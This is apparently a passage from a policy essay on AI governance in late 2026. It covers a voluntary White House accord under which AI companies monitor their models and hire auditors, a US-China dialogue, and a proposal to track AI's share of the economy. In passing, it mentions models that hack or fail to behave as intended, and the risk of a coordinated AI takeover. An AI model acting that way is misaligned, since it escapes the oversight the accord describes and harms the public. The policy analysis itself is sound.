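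Cooperation among some people can also harm others. Three governments strong enough to tax every AI company could easily agree to divide the proceeds only among their own citizens.

### Where coordination stands at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary, and the government appoints no common auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

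The companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to hold their first board committee meetings by then. For now, a company that missed a deadline would risk little more than embarrassment, though the signatories accept that governments may one day turn the measures into law, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports.

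The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The quoted wording covers models that hack, help people make weapons or fail to behave as intended, but doesn't mention wages, ownership or how many decisions people keep. A dispatching system that did exactly what a haulage company wanted would pass all four layers of control even if it replaced the company's staff. The accord could make a coordinated takeover somewhat harder, particularly if the auditors are good, but it does nothing about displacement.

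The United States and China have made a little diplomatic progress. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. These are sensible first steps between rivals, and the incident channel could later carry other kinds of reports.

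Xi Jinping and Trump disagreed publicly at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, with Xi urging the United States and China to coordinate on safety and Trump opposing global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A worldwide levy on AI-run holdings would be far more intrusive than any rule Trump was rejecting.

They did reach one understanding about keeping humans involved in decisions, though it covers only a small part of those decisions. Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the commitment appears in no written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime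 pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. The understanding also doesn't address the argument about soldiers, because one general could satisfy it by approving an attack by ten thousand drones, with no soldiers left to refuse the order.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that nobody should accept handing society over to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither the accord nor the talks with China include any similar measure.

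An easier first step would be to measure AI's role in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire will already be examining how each company uses its models, so they could collect the second figure for those companies without any new law. Governments would need figures like these before they could agree on a levy or detect evasion.
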